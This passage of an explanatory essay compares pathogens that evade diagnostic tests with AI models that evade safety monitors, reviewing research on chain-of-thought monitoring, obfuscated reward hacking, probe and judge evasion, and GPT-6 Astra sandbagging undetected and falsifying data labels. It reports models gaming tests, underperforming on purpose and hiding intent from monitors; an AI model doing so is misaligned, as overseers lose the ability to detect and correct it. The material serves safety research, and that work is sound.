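Deletions of the other gene, *pfhrp3*, looked older and seemed to have arisen several times. HRP2 tests should still detect parasites that have lost only *pfhrp3*, so testing is unlikely to explain those deletions. Feleke and colleagues propose that *pfhrp3* deletions spread for some other reason, and that parasites which then also lost *pfhrp2* gained a large advantage once clinics began to base treatment on the tests. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports deletions of both genes before HRP2 tests were in wide use, which fits this account and suggests that testing favoured a variety that already existed.

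The deletions in South America are the main difficulty for the theory. Researchers first reported them in Peru in 2010, and the deletions became common there in places that had never relied on HRP2 tests. Something other than testing can evidently favour them, perhaps an effect on how the parasites grow or spread, or the loss of other genes nearby. The DNA evidence from Ethiopia shows strong recent selection but cannot identify its cause. Test-based treatment is the most plausible cause there because it gives parasites that the tests miss a known and immediate advantage.

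### How fast undetectable parasites spread

*Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions* (Watson, Slater and colleagues, 2017) simulated what happens after clinics start using HRP2 tests. Selection was strongest where many sick people sought treatment and malaria was uncommon. More treatment means a larger s in the formula. Selection is weaker where malaria is common, partly because people there often carry several strains at once, and a single ordinary strain can trigger the test and the treatment that clears them all. Reducing malaria can therefore strengthen selection for parasites the test misses.

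In the simulations, total malaria increased as missed infections went untreated, most of all where transmission was low. Using microscopes as well slowed the spread of the deletion. Clinicians who treated patients despite negative results also slowed it, so disregarding the test helped keep it useful. Fevers from other diseases sped up the spread, because feverish people who also happened to carry parasites without the deletion tested positive and received treatment.

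The 2017 model's starting point now looks doubtful. Watson and colleagues calibrated it to a survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly of people without symptoms, and inferred that 6% of parasites there had lost *pfhrp2* before rapid tests arrived. A later study of patients with symptoms in the same regions, using better laboratory methods, found none infected with such parasites. This doubt affects the model's predicted dates but not its finding about which conditions favour the deletion.

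In October 2025, Watson, Tran and colleagues published an updated model in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*. Using repeated surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia, they estimated that a parasite without *pfhrp2* contributes 96.4% as much to new infections each day as an ordinary parasite. They also estimated that HRP3 triggers a positive result in 25% of infections in which every parasite lacks *pfhrp2*, with a wide uncertainty range of 14% to 41%.

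The model then estimated how long each region would take to go from missing 1% of clinical cases to the WHO's threshold of 5% if it used only HRP2 tests. In 73 of 106 countries, at least one region reached 5% within 20 years. Watson and colleagues class a region as high risk if it takes less than six years. A region that took exactly six years would reach 50% about 11 years later if the odds kept growing at the same rate. The 5% threshold therefore leaves some time to act, as long as surveys are being run.

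These timelines are very uncertain. Estimates of malaria prevalence in Yobe, a state in Nigeria, run from 10% to 40%, a range wide enough to move the state from the highest risk class to the lowest. Estimates of the gene's effect on the parasite's fitness rest on a few surveys from one part of Africa. The model forecasts that the deletion will spread south from the Horn of Africa through East Africa over the next 20 years, but it assumes that countries without surveys have no deletions. If they do have them, the forecast would be too optimistic.

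Published counts of affected countries differ. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* gives 42 countries with reports of *pfhrp2* deletions, while *Drug and diagnostic resistance threatens global malaria progress*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives 34 with deletions of either gene, six of them above 15%. Such counts are a poor guide to the size of the problem because they rise as more countries conduct surveys, and a country with a single rare finding counts as much as one where deletions are widespread.

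By October 2025, three countries had changed tests, but most others still relied on HRP2. National programmes distributed 395 million rapid tests of all kinds in 2024. LDH tests are less sensitive than HRP2 tests, and as of October 2025 the WHO had not prequalified a combined test that used LDH to detect *P. falciparum* and could also distinguish it from *P. vivax*, another common malaria parasite. Benin Web TV's *Journée mondiale du moustique* (2026) reports that the WHO prequalified new rapid tests in April 2026 but does not specify which proteins they detect.

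### The Swedish chlamydia variant

Unlike the malaria surveys, a bacterial infection in Sweden allows a comparison between places that used different tests. In 2006, laboratory staff in the county of Halland investigated an unexpected fall of about a quarter in detected chlamydia cases. They found a variant of the bacterium that had lost a short piece of DNA from its plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the main chromosome. Two widely used commercial tests, made by Abbott and Roche, targeted the missing piece. A test made by Becton Dickinson targeted a different sequence and could still detect the variant.

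Swedish counties had bought tests from different suppliers. The variant accounted for roughly a fifth to two-thirds of cases in counties whose laboratories had used the tests that missed it, compared with less than a fifth in the others. This is stronger evidence that testing drove the spread than a genetic pattern alone, although the counties may have differed in other ways and the variant could have started in one that used the affected tests. The gap narrowed after laboratories changed tests, which also suggests that the variant's main advantage had been escaping treatment.

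### Choosing AI models by what a monitor reports

AI developers can create a similar filter when they use a monitor's reports to decide what to keep and what to fix. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) discusses this problem for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument might rely partly on a monitor having read the model's chain of thought during testing and found no sign of harmful intentions. Schulz warns that developers select for misbehaviour the monitor misses if they patch the problems it finds, use its results to help choose training methods or suppress the outputs it flags. This can happen even if they never train a model against the monitor. Schulz argues that this effect exists but does not measure its size.

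The size of the effect depends on what each model inherits from the last. Patching a single model resembles the first row of the table above, where harm does not grow back. The model gets safer, but a clean report becomes weaker evidence about the faults that remain. Each new model brings new faults, and if these are unrelated to earlier decisions, the monitor will detect the usual proportion of them. Selection builds up when developers reuse data, methods or weights from models with clean reports, because these may carry over the causes of faults the monitor cannot see.

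### Validating against a detector and training against it

A misalignment detector is meant to identify models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a March 2025 post, AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argues that developers can safely use such a detector to accept or reject finished models, even if training against the same detector would ruin it.

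Suppose 30% of the models a developer trains are bad, and a detector flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 30 bad ones and 630 good ones pass, so a model that passes has a 30/660, or 4.5%, chance of being bad. If a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another from scratch. The new model is as likely to be bad as the first was, so if it passes, the chance that it is bad is still 4.5%, however many models failed before it. Retrying costs money, since the developer trains about 1.5 models on average to get one that passes, but it does not make the detector less accurate.

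Training against the detector could give a different result. MacDermott assumes that every bad model that fails is internally very similar to a bad model that passes. A small adjustment during training could then turn a fail into a pass without making the model better, and the probability that a passing model is bad would return to 30%. He considers this likely but acknowledges that it does not follow mathematically. He compares it to a donor looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well, but if the donor advertises the sentence and the prize in advance, anyone can look up the answer.

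The 4.5% assumes that the retries are independent, and a commenter on the post objected that they probably would not be. Most of a developer's methods may work if AI systems are easy to align, but perhaps none will if they are hard to align. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes the same objection and adds that successive attempts often differ only in a few settings and draw on ideas from the same people. If the attempts are related in these ways, each failure is a reason to trust the next model less.

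The table gives the probability that the first model to pass is bad, using the same detector and initial 30%. In the middle column, the developer's methods produce either 10% or 50% bad models, with equal probability, and the developer does not know which. In the last column, the models are either all bad or all good.

| Failures before the first pass | Independent models | Partly shared cause | Fully shared cause |
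|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 8.5% | 79% |

With a fully shared cause, a developer who keeps retrying until a model passes gets no protection from the detector. When the shared cause makes every model bad, one eventually passes by luck, so the developer still ends up with a bad model 30% of the time, the same as with no detector. Recording the failures and abandoning a method after one or two of them would avoid most of this. The reply to MacDermott recommends something similar, which is to use a good detector to learn which methods to throw out.

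The reason the detector misses bad models also matters. If its misses are random, passing a second test cuts the probability that a model is bad from 4.5% to 0.5%. If it always misses the same kind of fault, every bad model that passed once will pass again, while false alarms will eliminate more of the good models, so the probability rises slightly to 5.0%.

MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use validation scores to decide what to try next, rather than drawing models at random until one passes, and that they usually want the highest score they can get. He replies that machine-learning researchers have long used validation this way, and that it distorts their results much less than training on the same measure would. But ordinary validation usually measures the thing researchers care about, such as whether a program labels new photographs correctly, so the main source of error is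 chance. A misalignment detector measures a proxy, and if it has a blind spot, a search guided by its scores can drift towards it. Collecting more scores will not correct that error.

The reply also disputes that developers should always keep a detector out of training. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often good models pass than bad ones. In the example, the odds start at 70 to 30 and good models pass nine times as often, which gives 21 to 1. Training against the detector might reduce that factor of nine to one, but it might also produce more good models, especially if it shapes a model early, before it can deceive the detector. If the factor did fall to one, training would have to raise the share of good models from 70% to more than 95% to do better than using the detector only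 for validation.

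## Training that puts pressure on a model's readable reasoning

Whether a detector keeps working once developers train against it is partly an empirical question. The closest evidence comes from monitors that read a language model's chain of thought. Developers usually reward only the result of the reasoning, which puts little direct pressure on how the reasoning reads. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward makes that pressure direct, because the model is then also rewarded for reasoning that the monitor approves.

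### How a penalty changes what a model writes

In a typical set-up, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt consists of reasoning c followed by an output o, and it earns

reward = R(o) − λm(c),

where R scores the output, m is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A model can avoid the penalty by not hacking, or by hacking without writing anything the monitor recognises, and the reward treats both as improvements.

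Suppose honest attempts at a difficult coding task succeed 30% of the time, while reward hacking always succeeds. At the start, 50% of the model's attempts are honest, 49% are hacks it discusses openly, and 1% are hacks it doesn't discuss. The monitor catches 90% of the open hacks and 10% of the unspoken ones. With no false alarms and λ = 1, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, an open hack 0.1 and an unspoken hack 0.9. In the table, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

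| Rounds | Honest | Open hacks | Unspoken hacks | All hacks | Attempts raising an alarm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 44% | 88% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% | 7% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 43% | 21% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 89% | 10% | 11% |

Alarms fall throughout, but hacking falls for only about three rounds and then climbs to 89%. A developer who watched only the alarms would believe the penalty was still working. Without the 1% of unspoken hacks at the start, hacking would have fallen to 12% after ten rounds.

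### OpenAI's coding experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report a similar pattern in a real model. They trained a reasoning model from the same family as o3-mini on programming tasks and rewarded it for passing tests. During training, the model discovered two hacks that worked across many tasks and let it pass the tests without writing the required code.

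GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, monitored records of the attempts for reward hacking. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. The stronger model often stated the hack plainly in its reasoning, which is why a weaker model could monitor it. The researchers already knew about both hacks, and both were conspicuous, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how well such a monitor would catch something subtler.

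Baker and colleagues then added a penalty to the reward when the monitor flagged hacking. Without the penalty, the model learned to hack and its reasoning continued to reveal it. A modest amount of training with the penalty produced a model that hacked less and was more capable. Further training produced what they call obfuscated reward hacking, in which the model still hacked at a significant rate but its reasoning no longer showed the intent, so the monitor missed it.

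"Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the gains from training on the reasoning to keep it informative.

### Pressure on outputs alone

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reward is based only on the output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, where they trained models against monitors that could see only the output. They identify two causes. First, the same model writes the reasoning and the output, so a habit of producing innocent-looking outputs can spread to the reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking outputs, attempts with such reasoning tend to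 get higher rewards, and training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

Drori and colleagues reduced both effects by changing how the reward reaches the reasoning. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) cite later experiments in which obfuscation learned from output supervision carried over to other tasks.

A reward can also be wrong without involving any monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on identical prompts. One model in each pair earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other for something different. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward was for exceeding it. In another, the model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward was for favouring the one from Google's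 Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, a programming task, the faulty reward was for code that passed some tests but failed others.

Across three models and three tasks, models trained on the faulty reward hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning caught only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A stronger monitor helped slightly in the word-limit and programming tasks but caught no more hacks in the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

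Monitorability was low throughout training, so these experiments mostly show a signal that was missing from the start rather than one that faded. The hacks were also simple. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, and a program that counts words would catch it. Schulz, drawing on work by Emmons and colleagues, distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its result from reasoning that merely accompanies it. The findings may not carry over to a harmful task with many steps, where the model has more need to write its plan down. Yan and Hewitt improved detection by giving models a description of the reward during a second round of training, but this also caused more false alarms about some correctly trained models.

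### When rewards for reasoning and results conflict

Some rewards on reasoning should be harmless. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) try to predict which ones. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning, and ask whether the reasoning that leads to a high-scoring output also scores well.

Rewards for a model's output and for its reasoning are aligned if the rewarded reasoning helps produce the rewarded output. For example, a model might earn reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and a bonus for writing out the steps that lead to them. The rewards are orthogonal if the reasoning reward concerns something unrelated to the result, such as British spelling. They are in conflict if the most rewarded outputs come from reasoning that is penalised, as when a model earns reward for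 passing tests by any means but loses it for writing about cheating. The scheme predicts that aligned rewards will improve monitorability, orthogonal ones will leave it roughly unchanged and conflicting ones will reduce it. Zhou and Tao describe programming experiments with conflicting rewards in which the unwanted behaviour could persist after the model stopped discussing it.

This test is useful because developers can apply it before they start training, but they have to know what the output reward favours. A developer who wrongly believes that the tests cannot be cheated will conclude that a penalty for writing about cheating doesn't conflict with the output reward, when in fact it does. The scheme also can't be used to predict how Yan and Hewitt's models behave, since nothing in their reward depended on the reasoning.

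Training often makes a model more accurate, and a change in accuracy can make its behaviour easier or harder to predict. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore controlled for accuracy while varying the training incentive. It measured whether a monitor could use the model's reasoning to infer a hidden fact that influenced the model's answer. Penalties for long reasoning, and for drifting too far from the original model, had no consistent effect on monitorability. Penalising the model whenever the monitor guessed correctly reduced monitorability, which fits the scheme's prediction about conflicting rewards. Rewarding the model for being easy to monitor did not reliably make it easier to monitor, so the prediction about aligned rewards has weaker support.

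### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests in three ways how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In a process test, they use problems with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they ask the monitor about something they can check independently, such as whether the model's code exploits a flaw in the tests it must pass.

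The basic score, g-mean², is d(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The intervention tests adjust it for behaviour that would have occurred without the change. A perfect monitor scores 1, one that always or never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25. The score depends on the alarm threshold as well as on how informative the reasoning is. A monitor that catches 18% of harmful cases with no false alarms scores 0.18, below the 0.25 a coin flip would score, even though every alarm it raises is correct.

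Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but cost more to run. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scales then in use. OpenAI has since published datasets and code from this work so that other developers can report comparable results.

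### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought (CoT) during training, so the automated graders that supply rewards in reinforcement learning (RL) are not supposed to see it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders had seen it. A new automated check had found the error in past training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

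Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with this assessment. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, and OpenAI added information in response to its criticisms. The two main lines of evidence the review identifies are that letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and that the monitorability score stayed roughly constant over the affected parts of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

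Redwood's main reservation is that the evidence could miss an effect on rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of these, and the grader marked down only those. The penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, and neither line of evidence would be likely to detect this. Redwood guesses that the whole run could have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The penalized attempts would then contain about 150 million tokens, which could be a lot of training by the standards of published experiments.

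OpenAI tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of its experiments included more affected samples than any released model had, and the experiments did not change the properties OpenAI examined. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But rare admissions may respond to training at a different speed. Schulz says it is an open problem to compare the pressure needed to hide reasoning with the pressure a model has actually experienced, and these disclosures do not solve it.

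Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training, and another case involved Opus 4. The share of reasoning exposed doesn't reliably indicate the damage, because a grader that sees the reasoning may ignore it. But a policy of not grading reasoning needs automatic checks, since both companies broke the rule without noticing.

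Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading of the reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on unrevealing reasoning, and pressure on outputs can spread to the reasoning, as Drori and colleagues describe. Either effect might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI believes this happened without direct training pressure on the model's reasoning.

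OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on the tests from Guan and colleagues. When nobody prompted the models to evade a monitor, most of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was equally long, and in several tests it largely closed, but in two it remained even when the reasoning was long. A change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained a plausible independent justification and no sign of the influence. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but one that also saw the reasoning generally did worse.

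Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. This ability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning caused it. Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning grew over the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol.

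That correlation suggests that, even without pressure to hide anything, a model may leave less for a monitor to read because it needs to write less. However, OpenAI has not established the cause. The finding about reinforcement learning concerns control over the reasoning, so it does not show that monitorability fell during training.

Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which lets the model do more computation internally before it writes anything. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

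The results were worse when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. In one test, OpenAI asked the models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI did not mention monitoring, but substantially fewer when OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack. Seeing the actions helps when they are incriminating, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the full record, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors.

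OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors could still detect side tasks that Astra couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI argues that Astra is safe to release partly because it is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. By the alarm equation, this drop could reflect less misbehaviour, a lower detection rate or both. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted outcomes instead, which is more informative. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo also found that Astra often wrote that it was being tested, and it does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about alignment. The improvement is therefore probably real in the situations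 tested, but much less certain elsewhere.

OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. It has not said what the limit is.

### Should the monitor's verdict be part of the reward?

Developers have good reasons to use the monitor in training. If they know that a model is hacking and do nothing, further training will reinforce the hack, and Baker and colleagues got a better model from a modest amount of training against their monitor. Avoiding such training also does less to keep reasoning informative than it once seemed to, since Drori and colleagues, Yan and Hewitt, and OpenAI's experience with Astra all suggest that reasoning can become less informative in other ways.

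A large enough penalty might also work. In the table above, hacking earns 0.7 more than honest work before any penalty. Honest work earns more if λ(d − f) exceeds 0.7, where d is the detection rate for unspoken hacks and f is the false-alarm rate for honest attempts. With d at 10% and f at zero, any λ above 7 is enough. Zhou and Tao describe experiments with activation probes in which honest behaviour appeared once the penalty and a second one, for drifting from the original model, were both high enough.

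This argument is weak because d does not stay fixed. Training favours the unspoken hacks that the monitor is least likely to catch, and the necessary penalty grows without limit as d approaches f. Schulz reports that in the work by Emmons and colleagues, models could evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Training against the monitor can also destroy information that developers could otherwise use. If the reasoning openly describes a flaw in the tests, developers can repair the tests, which removes the incentive to hack without giving the model a reason to conceal its hacks.

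The benefits also tend to come early and the damage later, and a developer cannot tell from the monitor's alarms when one gives way to the other. The developer would need a separate measure of behaviour to know when to stop. If it is practical to apply that measure to every attempt, it can replace the monitor's verdict in the reward, which puts less direct pressure on the reasoning. The case for training on the verdict is therefore strongest when the separate measure is practical only for a regular sample of attempts, for example because each one takes an expert several hours to inspect.

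## Training against probes, model judges and human raters

Probes, model judges and human raters can all work without a chain of thought. Training can weaken their signals too, and how much depends on both the kind and the number of errors the monitor makes.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with known loopholes. In a coding task, the model could interfere with the tests that checked its program. In a medical task, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In a biography task, extra details earned double credit whether or not they were true. The model wrote no chain of thought. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order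 each time, because hacking can appear earlier or later by chance.

Their findings about evasion come from the coding task, where a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs. The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. One monitor, a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception, caught 51% of hacks in a test on coding answers, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other, a much larger language model (Qwen3 235B) acting as a judge, caught 67% with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. With either penalty, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

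### Semantic evasion and representation drift

A model can get past a probe by writing hacks of a kind the probe already misjudged before training. Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion. The model can also change internally, so that the same text produces different activations and a lower score, which they call representation drift. To tell the two apart, they ran the trained model's answers through the original model. A hack that also scores low on the original model is semantic evasion. Drift is the difference between the probe's scores on the two models for the same text.

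In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came before drift, which appeared only after hacking had become the model's usual behaviour. Someone who tested only the finished model would find both and might wrongly conclude that drift had let the hacking start.

The model processes text through a stack of 36 layers, and the drift was concentrated near the one that the probe read. Probes on much earlier or later layers showed no such fall in their scores. A second probe on a distant layer might therefore keep working despite the drift, but if it was trained on the same examples, it would probably share many of the errors that semantic evasion exploits.

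A probe's scores can drift even when the rate of hacking stays low. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on actual hacks from three of the unmonitored runs. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as the penalty, the model did not hack and the probe's scores did not drift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with the original probe, which had failed to stop the hacking.

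Drift can also happen when there are no hacks to hide. In one run, an oversensitive probe flagged about 60% of attempts at the start, but the model never learned to hack, so every alarm was false. Drift gradually removed nearly all of these alarms. This made the probe more accurate on what the model was doing, but the run doesn't show whether the probe would still have reacted to a hack.

### Random and patterned errors

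Wong and colleagues also built simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

Expected reward explains much of the result at 90%. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, but the monitor deducts 3 points 90% of the time, so the average reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. Around the time hacking emerges, honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them. They earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average, which is more than a successful hack earns.

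More generally, suppose the monitor correctly classifies a fraction *a* of both hacks and honest attempts, and a fraction *s* of honest attempts succeed. With these rewards, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking when *a* is greater than 1 − *s*/2, or 82.5% when *s* is 35%. The 70% monitor is below this threshold, with an expected reward of 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work, so expected reward cannot explain why it did as well as the real monitors. Part of the reason may be that the real monitors set a low standard.

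A model also cannot learn to exploit random errors. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks at first, and honest work earns 1.25 under both. The first monitor has a 10% chance of missing any hack, whatever it looks like. The second sees ten kinds of hack, equally common at first, and always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. Hacks initially earn 0.8 on average under both monitors, but the tenth kind earns the full 3.5 under the second. In the table, half the attempts are honest at the start, and the training rule is the same as in the earlier table on penalised reasoning.

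| Rounds | Hacks, random errors | Hacks, patterned errors | Detection rate, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 39% | 58% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 90% | 2% |
| 3 | 21% | 99% | 0.1% |

With random errors the detection rate stays at 90% throughout. An accuracy test before training would give the two monitors the same score.

Real judges show a milder version of this. Before training, Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, were almost equally accurate on coding answers, at 85.7% and 85.2%. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the model trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally held up better, but the researchers compared only four. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

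Changing judges after training recovers only part of the loss. In three of the runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. These estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from 12% to 51%. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might do better. Still, the judges evidently share weaknesses, so a second judge's approval is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

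### How large should the penalty be?

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward from hacking. But a larger penalty also gives the model more to gain from evasion, because an attempt that isn't flagged avoids the whole penalty. If the penalty is 6 points and a correct program earns 3, the model gains twice as much from avoiding a flag as from solving the problem.

To study this trade-off, Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the alarm threshold and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. They measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged. Runs with a larger relative penalty hacked less often (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, they also drifted more, but this relationship was much weaker (an absolute correlation of 0.24). The judges' penalties varied too little for a similar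 analysis.

Small or infrequent penalties failed because the model hacked anyway and received the occasional penalty, without evading the probe. At the other extreme, Wong and colleagues used a penalty that grew with the probe's score, up to 6 points. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote useless answers that the probe scored low. They count this as a form of evasion, though a developer who tracked only hacking and alarms would see both fall.

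Letting honest work earn more reward also discourages hacking, without making evasion more rewarding. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems, and every unmonitored run ended in hacking. On an easier set, it initially solved 49%, and 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. By the formula above, a monitor with random errors needs 90% accuracy when the success rate is 20%, but only about 75% when it is 49%.

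### Screening instead of penalties

Screening drops flagged attempts from the training update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. With probes, screening eliminated representation drift. A likely reason is that a penalty makes the reward for the unflagged version of a hack higher than for the flagged one, whereas screening removes the flagged version from the comparison. But a hack that the probe misses still gets full reward, and the model continued to hack through semantic evasion. With judges, screening was no better than a penalty.

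Screening can fail even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues removed every true hack from training, and the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it tampered with the tests and did not otherwise solve the problem. Answers that tampered but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model could learn to tamper from them. Failed attempts at tampering stayed in too. A penalty would at least have discouraged the hacks themselves instead of only withholding their reward.

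This suggests that screening should be broad enough to remove the behaviours that surround a hack. On the medical and biography tasks, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold and added easier problems. They also added screening for the probes and used a more capable model for the judges. On the medical task, both monitors then reduced agreement with patients' mistakes to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biography task, the judge succeeded but the probe barely helped. The probe had caught 68% of fabrications in a test, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

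The wider screening discarded a large share of the harmless answers in the successful medical runs, where the probe had a false-alarm rate of 48%. The model's medical performance fell only slightly, but a developer with less training data might not be able to discard so much of it. The researchers also chose the thresholds for these two tasks using examples of the behaviour they wanted to prevent, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

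These results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers could label exactly. A larger model might find subtler ways around a monitor, and real hacks are likely to be more varied, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the incentive to exploit a monitor's systematic errors doesn't depend on model size.

### When the same pressure produces honesty

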